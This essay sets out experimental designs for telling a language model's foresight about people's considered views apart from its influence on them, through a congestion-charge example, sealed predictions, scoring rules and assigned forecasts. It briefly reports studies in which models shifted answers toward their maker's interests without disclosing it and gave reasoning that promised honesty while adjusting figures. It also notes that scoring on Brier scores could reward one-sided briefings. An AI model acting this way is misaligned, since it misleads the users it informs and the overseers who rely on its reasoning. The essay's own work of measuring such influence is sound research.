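# Experimental designs that separate a model's foresight about considered endorsement from its influence on it

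## The problem: a forecaster that also supplies the information

A city council is considering a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours. It asks a language model whether a certain resident would support the charge after thinking it through, and the model predicts that the resident would. The council then has the same model write a two-page summary of the facts and arguments. The resident reads it, thinks it over, and ends up supporting the charge. The prediction may have come true because the model had picked up something about the resident, or because the summary tends to persuade readers to support the charge. The council can't tell which from these events alone. It would need an experiment in which similar people reflect on different material or never learn what the model predicted.

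Interest in such predictions comes from an old worry about building AI to serve people's wishes as they stand. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that a very capable AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, reasoned better and had longer to deliberate. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), he proposed this because present wishes are often ignorant, inconsistent or self-destructive. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject it as a final standard because it still defines correctness by what people would want, and someone must still solve the whole problem of extrapolating that. Yet they too call for systems that learn what people would prefer given accurate information about consequences. More modest versions already exist. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*,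 describe systems in which a language model writes candidate statements of a group's view and predicts how each member would rate them. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a model leads users through a reflective dialogue to learn their preferences. In both designs, the model takes part in the thinking whose result it has to estimate.

*Considered endorsement* is what a person approves of after a stated process of informed reflection, measured at the end of that process. The definition includes the process because people often have no settled preference before they are asked. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on this point, including the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, even though the odds are identical. A *briefing* is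 the text or conversation that gives a person information and arguments to reflect on. *Foresight* is how much more accurately a model predicts considered endorsement than a simple baseline does, when the model did not affect the reflection. *Influence* is the change in considered endorsement that the model's involvement in the reflection causes. It can work through what the briefing includes, omits or emphasises (*content influence*), or through people learning the prediction or learning that one exists (*disclosure influence*).

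Machine-learning researchers have studied part of this problem. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues called predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome they are about. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a bank's estimate of a client's creditworthiness, which sets the interest rate on the loan and so changes the client's finances. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes the stronger claim that all predictions about people have this effect.

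Economists proved in 1954 that a prediction can influence its outcome and still be calibrated, meaning that events with a forecast probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), calibrated predictions of this kind are always achievable. So a forecaster's good record may be partly due to its own effect on events, and a longer record of the same sort would not show whether it is. In most of the cases in this literature, a prediction affects the outcome when someone publishes it or acts on it. The model in the congestion-charge case can also affect the outcome by writing what the resident reads.

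### Splitting the hit rate

Let Y(b,d) be a person's considered endorsement, for or against, under briefing source b and disclosure d. The source b is M if the model under test wrote the briefing and H if a human author did. The disclosure d is 1 if the person sees the prediction and 0 if it stays hidden. Each person has four potential endorsements, one for each combination of b and d, but an experimenter can observe only one of them, because nobody can reflect on the same question for the first time twice. If the experimenter assigns briefings at random, though, the average endorsement in one group estimates what the average would have been in the others had they read the same briefing.

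A(b,d) is the hit rate: the share of people for whom Y(b,d) matches the prediction that the model made about them. The predictions have to be the same ones in every condition, or the comparison is worthless. The baseline is the hit rate of the crudest forecast available, that everyone keeps their initial opinion. The model's apparent success, with its own briefing and its prediction on show, then splits as follows:

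A(M,1) − baseline = [A(M,1) − A(M,0)] + [A(M,0) − A(H,0)] + [A(H,0) − baseline]

The first bracketed term measures disclosure influence by comparing people who saw the model's prediction with people who did not, where both groups read the model's briefing. The second measures content influence by comparing people who read the model's briefing with people who read a human one, where neither group saw the prediction. The third measures foresight, the margin by which the model beats the baseline among people who reflected without any input from the model.

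The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation holds for any data. It has a precedent in *Performative Power* (2022), which splits the performance of a firm's predictor into a part due to learning (fitting the population as it was) and a part due to steering (changing the population), and calls the split a tautology. The equation is still useful because it shows which groups an experimenter needs to recruit.

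As a hypothetical example, suppose 60% of people keep their initial opinion, so the baseline is 60%, and A(H,0) is 66%, A(M,0) is 80% and A(M,1) is 84%. The model's developer could truthfully report that it predicts considered endorsement with 84% accuracy, 24 points better than assuming nobody changes their mind. Of those 24 points, 6 are foresight (66 − 60), 14 are content influence (80 − 66) and 4 are disclosure influence (84 − 80), so three quarters of the apparent skill disappears when someone else writes the briefing and the prediction stays hidden.

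The baseline has to come from the readers of the human briefing. A briefing that changes more minds leaves fewer people with their initial opinion, so a baseline taken from the model's own readers would tend to be lower and make the model look better. Any of the bracketed terms can be negative. Some people who learn that a machine has predicted their opinion will resist the prediction, and *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) counts such self-negating predictions as performative alongside self-fulfilling ones. If A(M,1) had been 77% in the example, disclosure influence would have been −3 points, meaning that disclosing the prediction had lowered the model's measured accuracy.

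### What the hit rate misses

Influence can change many people's views without changing the hit rate. Suppose 100 people read the human briefing. The model predicted support for 50 of them and opposition for the other 50, and was right for 33 people in each group, so the hit rate is 66% and 50 people support the charge. Now suppose 100 similar people read the model's briefing instead, and it turns 20 would-be opponents into supporters. If the model had predicted support for ten of them and opposition for the other ten, ten misses become hits and ten hits become misses. The hit rate is still 66% and the middle bracket is zero, but support has risen from 50% to 70%. A trial must therefore report the mean shift alongside the hit rates. This is the average of Y(M,0) minus the average of Y(H,0), with support counted as 1 and opposition as 0.

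This matters in practice because a model can shift people in a direction nobody asked for. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) examined conversations in which a language model helped people think through dilemmas without arguing for a side, and found that their value priorities shifted temporarily towards personal concerns. Such a shift need not match any prediction about those people.

Content influence includes both steering and better teaching. Suppose the human author of the congestion-charge briefing did not know that the council would spend the revenue on buses, and the model's briefing said so. Some readers support the charge because of the buses. They are better informed than the readers of the human briefing, and the forecast was about informed people, so it seems wrong to count their agreement against the model. Yet they add to the middle bracket just as they would if the model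 had persuaded them with a misleading chart. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which judges models' influence by comparison with deliberative polls (surveys of a random sample before and after balanced information and discussion), acknowledges the same difficulty: a model might push opinion the opposite way from the poll and still be the better influence. It suggests investigating how the model and the poll each changed people's minds, with more suspicion if the divergence benefits the company that made the model. That seems right, so 14 points of content influence are a reason to read the briefing closely, but not yet a finding of manipulation.

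Another difficulty is that the model's forecast may be about a different briefing from the one the resident reads. Say the model's briefing spends a page on air quality, while the human author's spends that page on shopkeepers' losses. A resident with asthma might well support the charge after reading the first and oppose it after reading the second. If the model forecast support after its own briefing, opposition after the human one does not refute that forecast, but A(H,0) will still count it as a miss. The model correctly predicted its own effect on a reader, which the definition of foresight deliberately excludes.

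The remedy is to specify the process in advance, in terms that more than one briefing could satisfy, and to try several briefings written by humans. If the hit rate varies widely between competent human authors, the problem is more likely to be the question, which may have no considered answer stable enough for anyone to forecast. Revel and Pénigaud make a similar claim about whole populations. They argue that there are reasonable representations of a collective will, but that the will itself doesn't exist independently of the procedure for finding it.

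### One opinion behind both the forecast and the briefing

Content influence can occur even if the model doesn't remember its prediction or write to make it come true. Suppose the model has an opinion, only in the sense that it usually gives the same answer when asked for its own view. When asked to predict what people will conclude, it projects that answer onto them. When asked for a briefing, it finds the arguments on that side clearer and more numerous, and writes accordingly. The briefing then pulls readers towards the prediction, even if the model produced the two in separate conversations with no access to the other, because both reflect the same opinion.

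Suppose a model that favours the charge predicts that every resident will support it, a forecast that uses no information about any individual. If 55% of people support the charge after a human's briefing and 70% after the model's, the forecast's accuracy rises from 55% to 70% without any intent to persuade. Hiding the prediction from the briefing's author would not remove this gain.

The projecting half of this problem is known in psychology as the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their choices. Lee Ross and colleagues demonstrated it in 1977 by asking students what they would do in everyday dilemmas and what share of other people would do the same. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, ran four of those dilemmas on four models of the time. Each model played 40 invented students, varied by name, gender and nationality. When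 the models could choose freely, they mostly gave the same answer in all 40 roles, which left no second group to compare, so the experimenters assigned the choices. They told the model which option it had picked and asked what percentage of the public would agree. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between an option's estimated popularity when the model was told it had picked that option and when it was told it had picked the alternative. Without the effect, the gap would be zero.

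| Dilemma | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | People, 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper, alone or in a group | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Supermarket, sign or refuse | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Traffic ticket, pay or contest | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Space research, vote for or against | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 17.2 |

Twelve of the sixteen gaps were statistically significant, three for each model, though only four were larger than the human figure. Their sizes were erratic. Mixtral's gap, for instance, was almost zero on the term paper question and 40 points on the supermarket question. The estimates also depended on the text that came before them. When Choi and colleagues supplied reasoning against the assigned choice on the supermarket question, the gap changed sign in all four models. This is a reason not to have a model draft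 a briefing and make its forecast in the same conversation.

These results are dated, since the models are from early 2024 or before. They also measure how far a model's estimate follows a choice the experimenters assigned to it, which is quite different from an opinion of its own. More recently, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 everyday statements and whether most people would, and compared the answers with ratings from 2,046 people. The models answered the two questions alike about 90% of the time. Projection would produce that pattern, but so would holding views that most people do share, and the figure alone can't distinguish the two.

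Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, included the 1977 experiment among twelve classic studies that they reran on ten more recent models. Agreement with the human conclusions was poor overall, averaging 0.397 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this score pools all twelve studies and so does not show how much these models project. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found the reverse of the human effect, with models underestimating agreement by 3.8 to 18.5 points. Bose explains that this number means little because the "others" in the test were repeated samples of the same model, which agree with one another far more than people do, and proposes using an outside reference population instead.

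The evidence on the model's role as writer is more current. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing a prompt detail that should make no difference changed models' answers. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the investment was in OpenAI. In another test, closer to a briefing, a user considering a move to a duller job asked for research on how much it matters that a job is interesting. The weight Claude models gave to interest depended on which companies were involved. GPT models showed no such bias on the investment question, and the paper describes many of the biases as small. But the models mostly did not disclose them, and in an estimation task Claude models' reasoning repeatedly included promises of an honest figure while the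 models adjusted it towards the result that would send money to a good cause. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a weak check on whether its views have influenced a briefing.

The evidence thus makes the shared source plausible for current models but doesn't show how large its effect is, and the size will surely differ from question to question. A trial can test for projection with little extra work. The experimenter asks the model for its own answer to each question in a separate conversation, then checks whether its wrong predictions favor that answer more often than the opposing one. The check should use people who read the human briefing, because the model's briefing may have persuaded its own readers to adopt the model's opinion, which would make a projected prediction correct.

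## Sealing predictions before anyone reflects

Every hit rate in the equation refers to the same set of predictions, so experimenters need to keep those predictions fixed during a trial, usually by sealing them. To make a *sealed prediction*, the experimenter records, time-stamps and hides it before anyone writes the briefing or reflects. Psychologists and medical researchers do much the same when they pre-register a study by filing its hypotheses and planned analysis with a public registry before the data come in.

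In the congestion-charge case, the council would first settle the exact wording of the question, the reflection process (say, a two-page briefing, an hour to think and a final answer the next day) and the scoring rule. It would then ask residents for their initial opinions and give these to the model, because the rival forecast that nobody changes their mind uses them too. Once the model has made its predictions, the council would save them in a file with the prompt, the settings and the exact model version. To prove later that nobody edited the file, the council can publish its hash, a short string computed from the contents that would change if even one prediction did. Nobody would write the briefing until these steps were complete.

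The experimenter should save the output itself because it may not be possible to produce it again. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, used a dated snapshot of GPT-5.4 because a model without one can change silently between queries. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, a preregistered study of 125 countries, includes a late test on Claude Haiku 4.5 because Anthropic had by then retired the version used in the main study. The prompt also matters. When GPT-5.4 had to answer without reasoning, the order of the two options affected its answers about five times as much as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. Even with an identical prompt, it repeated its answer only about 92% of the time, so the plan should also say how many times the model will answer and which answer counts.

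Sealing stops anyone from revising a prediction once the answers start to come in. It also makes selective reporting visible, since outsiders can see which questions, models and scoring rules the council committed to. A scoring rule that can be changed later can make worthless predictions look accurate. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) illustrate this in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* with an imaginary forecaster whose predictions for 156 experimental comparisons are pure noise. They calculated how often it would pass a test of accuracy that a forecast of "no effect" fails. With the margin of error fixed in advance, it would pass in about 1.6 of the comparisons. If someone chose the margin for each comparison after looking at the predictions, it could pass in about 49.

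Sealing keeps participants from seeing the prediction, which removes the A(M,1) − A(M,0) term from the model's apparent success. In the earlier hypothetical example, the hit rate would fall from 84% to 80%. It would stay above the 66% rate among readers of the human briefing because a sealed prediction can still shape a briefing that the same model writes. If the model predicts and writes in separate conversations, it can't see the prediction while writing, but it still has the opinion behind it. To find out whether knowing the prediction affects the writing, an experimenter would have to give the model a randomly chosen prediction before it writes.

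### Hiding that a prediction exists

Participants may know that a sealed prediction exists even if they never see it. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether that knowledge alone changes what people choose. They ran a version of Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment about a predictor and two boxes. Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if the predictor has forecast that the participant will take only Box B ("one-boxing"), and nothing if it has forecast that they will take both ("two-boxing"). The contents are already fixed when the participant chooses, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B. One-boxing makes sense only to someone who treats their choice as a sign of what the predictor foresaw.

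The four studies had 1,305 participants, and no algorithm made predictions in any of them. In Study 1, half of the 200 participants read that an AI system had predicted their choice, and half read that a random picker wheel had settled the contents of Box B. Study 2 repeated this with 601 people, some of whom first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot running on GPT-4.1. Study 3 gave 303 people hypothetical everyday decisions with the same structure. In one, a company has already decided whether to hire the participant, based on a prediction about whether they will go to interviews elsewhere, and a rival company now offers an interview. The table gives the share of one-boxing choices, or their equivalent in the everyday scenarios.

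| Study | Random device or no prediction | AI prediction | Human expert's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: boxes | 26.0% | 41.0% | not tested |
| 2: boxes, no chat | 15.3% | 45.0% | not tested |
| 2: boxes, after a chat or trial draws | 15.3% | 42.0% | not tested |
| 3: everyday scenarios | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

Chatting with the AI made no significant difference, and a human expert's prediction had a somewhat larger effect than an AI's. Participants in Study 2 knew nothing about the AI's record, yet on average guessed it would be right about 62% of the time. With these payoffs, even someone who treats their own choice as evidence of the prediction should give up the guaranteed dollar only if they expect the AI to be right more than 67% of the time. One-boxers and two-boxers also gave similar estimates, so belief in the AI's accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

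The 201 participants in Study 4 played five rounds and saw the result after each. The AI "predicted" one-boxing every time for about half of them and two-boxing every time for the rest. Over the five rounds, the share of choices that matched these fixed predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, which Naito and Shirado consider consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation. In the group where the AI always predicted two-boxing, Box B was empty in every round, so one-boxers earned nothing. They saw why, and many switched to taking both boxes. People who had never heard of a prediction would probably do the same if Box B kept turning up empty. In the group where the AI always predicted one-boxing, one-boxers earned $3 a round, and the share of participants who one-boxed stayed flat. If the AI's authority had been persuading people, that share should have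 risen. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy did not rise either.

Study 4 had no control group without a predictor. Naito and Shirado left out a random device because it can't be used to convey a lasting expectation about a person without deception. But a group that faced an always-empty Box B, with no mention of AI, would show how much of the increase is ordinary learning. The predictions did fulfil themselves in a loose sense, since they set the payoffs. In a briefing trial this can't happen, because residents earn nothing by agreeing with a forecast. In support of the authority reading, 30.6% of the group with the empty boxes still took only Box B in the last round, twice the share under the random device in Study 2.

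Learning can't explain the results of the first three studies, in which people chose before they had any feedback. The size of the effect in a briefing trial is much harder to estimate. Participants in those studies had a reason to think about the prediction, since a reward depended on it, while a resident weighing a congestion charge has no reason to. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because some participants said they had tried to do the opposite of what the AI would predict.

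Participants should not learn that a prediction exists until they have given their final answer, since the experimenter loses little by staying silent. The experimenter can tell them afterwards and offer to delete their data. A trial designed to measure the influence of disclosure needs three groups: people who know nothing of a prediction, people who know only that one exists, and people who see it. If everyone knows that a prediction exists, comparing the groups cannot show the effect of knowing, because all of them are subject to it.

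### Scoring predictions of change

The baseline in the equation is called the *persistence baseline* because it assumes that opinions persist. On a question where 90% of people keep their initial opinion, a model that is right about 90% of final positions has shown no foresight. Scoring predictions of change is more informative, because the overall hit rate doesn't show how many of the predicted switches happened or how many switches the model missed. Suppose that 40 of 100 residents switch sides and that the model is right about 66 of the 100, six more than the baseline. If it named 30 people as likely to switch and 18 of them did, then 60% of the people it named changed their minds, compared with 40% of residents overall, but it missed 22 of the 40 who switched.

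Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that a model can predict people's answers relatively well and still predict poorly how an intervention changes them. They had three small, older models predict the answers of 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of changing climate attitudes and behaviour. On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points, compared with 23 to 24 for simple regressions fitted to human data. But their predictions of the interventions' average effect were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error. Showing the models examples from similar respondents gave the best predictions of individual answers but made the predicted effects worse in eight of nine tests. A developer who tunes a model on final positions could therefore make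 it worse at predicting who or what will change.

Hit rates also ignore confidence, since a forecast of 51% and one of 99% both count as predicting support. The experimenter can ask for probabilities instead and grade them with a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with support counted as 1 and opposition as 0. Lower is better. Suppose that residents of a certain kind support the charge 70% of the time. The expected scores for three forecasts are:

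- 70%: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21
- 100%: 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30
- 50%: 0.7 × 0.5² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.25

The score has to square the difference because, with the plain difference, the accurate forecast of 70% would average 0.42 and the overconfident one 0.30, which would reward exaggeration.

The baseline must also be a probability. If 40% of residents switch, a forecast that everyone is certain to keep their opinion has a Brier score of 0.40, which almost any cautious model would beat. A fairer baseline gives each resident a 60% chance of keeping their opinion, which scores 0.24. The council could get the 60% figure from a pilot study.

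Another possible benchmark is a second person's answer to the same question. Abdel Haq and colleagues showed Americans pairs of invented life stories that differed in things such as income, lifespan, work and family, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. They gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs before publishing the human results. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. Across 24,612 choices by 2,051 people, the correlation between the model and a person was 0.33 when the model answered directly and 0.36 when it reasoned first, or roughly 66% and 68% agreement.

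Another person is a weaker benchmark than it sounds, because people have their own tastes and answer somewhat inconsistently. Respondents asked again four weeks later chose the same story only 74% of the time. The model was more consistent, and Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that it picked the majority's true preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. Telling it about a respondent's age, family and attitudes did not meaningfully improve its predictions. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.4 can predict what Americans in general prefer, but not that it can predict where one resident will depart from the majority. A stricter benchmark would be the majority answer among several other people who read the same briefing. The study also measured immediate preferences, at a median of about two minutes per choice, rather than considered endorsement.

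### A separate forecast for each briefing

If a resident would support the charge after one briefing and oppose it after another, no single prediction can be right in both cases. The model can instead give a *conditional forecast*, with one probability that the resident will support the charge after reading the model's briefing and another for a human author's briefing. The council assigns the briefings at random and scores each probability only on the residents who read that briefing.

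The difference between the two probabilities is the model's prediction of its own content influence. In the earlier example, support was 50% after the human briefing and 70% after the model's. If the model's forecasts averaged 52% and 56%, it predicted a shift of 4 points and produced one of 20. Its developer should then be wary of any assurance from the model that its briefings are neutral. If the forecasts averaged 50% and 70%, the model predicted its influence accurately. That wouldn't make the influence acceptable, but the council could have asked for the forecasts first and chosen a different briefing.

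Nobody can read both briefings with a fresh mind, so the council can't check the predicted difference for any one resident. But it can sort residents by the size of the predicted difference and check whether the briefings' effects differ more among residents for whom the model predicted a larger difference. It could also collect a second set of forecasts after both briefings are written, and seal it before anyone reads the briefings. If the second set is much more accurate than the first, the model can judge the effect of a finished text but did not anticipate what it would write.

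Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, worked out when a correct forecast of this kind exists and when a score encourages the forecaster to give it. They start with self-defeating forecasts. If a forecast of many Covid infections leads a government to impose social distancing, few infections follow, and there may be no single forecast that would have come true. Making separate forecasts with and without distancing avoids the problem, provided the forecast affects infections only through the decision about distancing. In a briefing trial, the equivalent condition is that the forecast affects residents only through the text they read, which is another reason not to show them the forecast.

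Even when a correct answer exists, an ordinary proper scoring rule can reward a false one. In one of their examples, restated in terms of briefings, the council will use whichever of two briefings the model expects to win more support, and the true figures are 50% for the first and 25% for the second. If the model reports both correctly, the council uses the first briefing, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the model reports 20% for the first, the council uses the second, and the score improves to about 0.19. The model is not penalized for the false forecast because nobody reads the first briefing. Random assignment removes this incentive, since both briefings then have readers whatever the model reports.

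Brier scores are still a problem when the forecaster also writes one of the briefings. Even a perfectly accurate forecast has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), where p is the share of readers who end up in support. That is 0.25 if readers split evenly but only 0.09 if 90% of them agree. A developer who trained a model on its Brier scores might teach it to write one-sided briefings, because uniform opinion is easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the squared error (p − f)², where f is the forecast, so that an accurate forecast scores zero however divided the readers are. In practice p comes from a sample of n readers, and the estimate subtracts p(1 − p)/(n − 1) to correct for chance. This removes the reward for making people agree, but a model could still write its briefing to bring p into line with an earlier forecast, so the trial still needs readers of a human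 briefing.

### How well models forecast experiments

Researchers have already asked language models to predict how much an experimental treatment will change people's answers, and predicting the difference between two briefings is a small version of that task. In 2024 Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 simulated the respondents, and its predictions correlated at 0.85 with 476 real effects, equalling or beating human forecasters.

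A correlation can be high even if every forecast is far too large. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026, and Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 ranked treatments well but predicted effects about twice their real size. Shao and colleagues rescored the predictions against a forecast of no effect. With an allowed error of 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), GPT-4 passed their test on 58 of 156 comparisons, while the no-effect forecast passed on 72. GPT-4's forecasts were still informative. They passed on 16 comparisons where the no-effect forecast failed, and scaling them by a factor estimated from the other studies lowered their mean squared error from 10% to 66% below that of the no-effect forecast.

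Newer models need less correction. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised trials, and compared their forecasts with results that came out after each model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra, the most recent model, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, and its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for forecasting no effect and 0.035 for forecasting the average effect in the other papers. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time.

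These were mostly economic interventions, and evidence on attitudes is less encouraging. Shao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate respondents in two experiments that told people how many others support action on climate change. Real participants' beliefs about what others think moved by 0.351 standard deviations, but the simulated respondents' beliefs moved by only 0.065. They singled out this result after looking at the data, so it needs a fresh test. If it holds, Sonnet 5.5 errs in the opposite direction from GPT-4, and an experimenter can't correct one model's forecasts with a factor estimated on another. The method may be partly responsible, since Sonnet 5.5 had to answer as one respondent after another, while Vivalt asked models directly for the size of the effect. None of these studies had a model forecast the effect of a text it had written, which a conditional forecast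 in a briefing trial requires.

### Why the outcomes must be unpublished

A model that has read an experiment's results can "forecast" them from memory. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that o3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 could all identify a human experiment on price bubbles from its instructions, naming the paper's title and authors. Sonnet 5.5 recognised one of the two climate experiments in all 20 attempts, although in the formal test it never reproduced the published figure that the treatment relied on. A model can recognise a study without remembering its results, but an experimenter who sees only a correct forecast can't tell whether it came from memory.

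A forecaster may, however, use general knowledge about people. If a model has learned from thousands of articles that people view a charge more favorably once they hear where the money goes, and applies this to a new case, that counts as foresight. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, warn that a model can produce the reaction experimenters expect by extrapolating from text about how people react. That is a serious objection when the question is whether the model shares a human mental process, as it is in their paper, but not when the question is whether the model can predict reactions.

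To separate the two, experimenters use outcomes that were unpublished when the model's training data ended. The data can have been collected earlier, as long as nobody released them before the cut-off. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) tests a model with an April 2023 cut-off on answers from a 2021 household survey, which the organisers released only in October 2024. Hewitt and colleagues found that accuracy remained high on the studies in their archive that were still unpublished.

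Cut-off dates alone are not quite enough, because results often appear in talks, abstracts and on authors' websites before the paper is published. Vivalt searched for such traces, excluded any paper that had them, and prompted the models to report any results they recalled. The models reported none from the remaining papers but did recall some from the excluded ones. Vivalt also removed the papers each model had forecast best, up to half the sample, and the models still beat the average-effect benchmark on the rest.

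A sealed prediction about a new trial largely avoids the problem, since the outcome doesn't exist yet when the model predicts it. The exception is a trial that reuses a published question and briefing. If the council copied its materials from an earlier deliberative poll on congestion charging, the model might remember how much support rose there and raise its forecast for every resident. The council should therefore write new materials, turn off the model's web search while it predicts, and, if the trial has several rounds, keep the early results private until the last round is over.

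## Giving the briefing's author a false forecast

Sealing a prediction hides it from the briefing's author as well as its readers. In ordinary use, though, a model may well have its own forecast available while it writes, and a council would want to know how that affects the text. Robert Rosenthal, a psychologist at Harvard, raised a similar concern about researchers in the 1960s. He argued that they tend to get the results they expect because they unintentionally treat participants slightly differently. His *expectancy control design* measures this effect by independently varying the treatment a participant gets and the treatment the experimenter believes the participant got.

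J. R. Burnham used the design in 1966 with 23 rats, each of which learned a T-shaped maze under a different experimenter. About half the rats had lost part of the brain to surgery. The rest had a sham operation that cut the skull but left the brain intact. Burnham labelled each rat "lesioned" or "unlesioned" for its experimenter, and about half the labels were false. The table gives each group's average performance as a standardised rank, where higher is better.

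| | Labelled "lesioned" | Labelled "unlesioned" |
|---|---|---|
| Brain lesion | 46.5 | 49.0 |
| Sham operation | 48.2 | 58.3 |

On average, the label made a difference of 6.3 points and the lesion 5.5. If all the labels had been true, Burnham would have had only the 46.5 and the 58.3, and would have attributed the whole 11.8-point gap to the lesion.

The effect sizes are not very reliable. With only 23 animals, the label's effect could easily have exceeded the lesion's by chance, and most of the label's effect comes from the intact rats. Expectancy effects may also be unusually large in rats. When Rosenthal and Donald Rubin reviewed 345 expectancy experiments in 1978, the average effect ranged from 0.14 standard deviations in laboratory interviews to 1.73 in animal learning.

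### From labels to briefings

Applying this design to briefings relies on an analogy, since Burnham's experimenters handled their animals and a briefing's author may never meet the reader. The nearest precedent is a study by John Adair and J. S. Epstein. They recorded experimenters reading standard instructions while expecting either high or low ratings from participants, then played the tapes to new participants with no experimenter present. The ratings still moved towards what the speaker had expected, as much as they had in person. So a recording can convey the speaker's expectation even when the wording is the same for everyone. A briefing's author can't convey an expectation through tone of voice, but might do so through word choice.

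In the congestion-charge case, the council would toss a coin for each resident. On heads, it tells the author that the resident is forecast to end up supporting the charge, and on tails, opposing it. This is an *assigned forecast*. The author, model or human, writes a briefing for that resident, who reads it without seeing the forecast. (Naito and Shirado's fixed predictions, by contrast, went to the people they were about.)

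Let p₁ be the share who end up in support when the author expected support, and p₀ the share who do so when the author expected opposition. If half the residents get each forecast, the share whose final view matches the assigned forecast is

m = ½p₁ + ½(1 − p₀) = ½ + ½(p₁ − p₀)

If the forecast makes no difference to the briefing's effect, p₁ equals p₀ and half the forecasts match, however popular the charge is. Each point of difference between p₁ and p₀ changes the match rate by half a point, so even a match rate of 57% implies that p₁ − p₀ is 14 points, for instance 64% support under one assignment and 50% under the other.

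The 50% benchmark assumes that the forecasts are split evenly between support and opposition. If 60% of the forecasts were for support and 70% of residents ended up supporting the charge anyway, 54% of the forecasts would match without any influence (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). The difference in support between the two forecast groups is safer to report because it doesn't depend on the split.

Detecting a 14-point difference four times out of five takes about 400 residents, and a 5-point difference takes about 3,100. Those figures assume a separate briefing for each resident. If the author writes one text per forecast and 200 people read each, any difference may only reflect that one draft was better than the other. Burnham reduced the effect of this kind of chance difference by using 23 experimenters, one per rat.

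The council can also cross the assigned forecasts with the model's sealed predictions, which gives a table like Burnham's. The sealed prediction takes the place of the lesion, although nobody can assign it at random. Suppose that the model predicted support for half the residents, and that these shares ended up in support:

| | Author told "support" | Author told "oppose" |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed prediction: support | 84% | 70% |
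| Sealed prediction: oppose | 44% | 30% |

If the council had given the author the real predictions, it would have seen only the 84% and the 30%, a hit rate of 77%. The hit rate is 63% when the author was told the opposite of the sealed prediction. The sealed predictions are of the same kind in both cases, so the 14-point difference comes from what the author was told.

Any slant in the briefings that is the same under both assignments cancels out. If the model favours the charge and its briefings add 20 points of support whichever forecast it receives, p₁ − p₀ is zero. Assigning a forecast therefore detects influence that comes from the author knowing a prediction, but misses the shared-source route, in which one opinion shapes both the forecast and the text.

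### A firewall between forecaster and author

In a third group, the author gets no forecast. This *firewall* is worth having as a policy, and in a trial it also shows which forecast has more influence. Suppose support is 64% when the author expects support and 50% when the author expects opposition. If it is 57% with the firewall, the two forecasts have equal and opposite effects. If it is 63%, nearly all the influence comes from authors who expected opposition, and the council should look at what those authors chose to stress.

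With a human author, a firewall mostly means not letting the author see the forecast. With a model, having a second copy write the briefing in a fresh conversation, with no shared memory or files, is weak protection, because the copy has the same opinions and can often work out the forecast itself. Models usually repeat their answer to an identical prompt, so a copy that sees the same facts about a resident will probably expect the same outcome.

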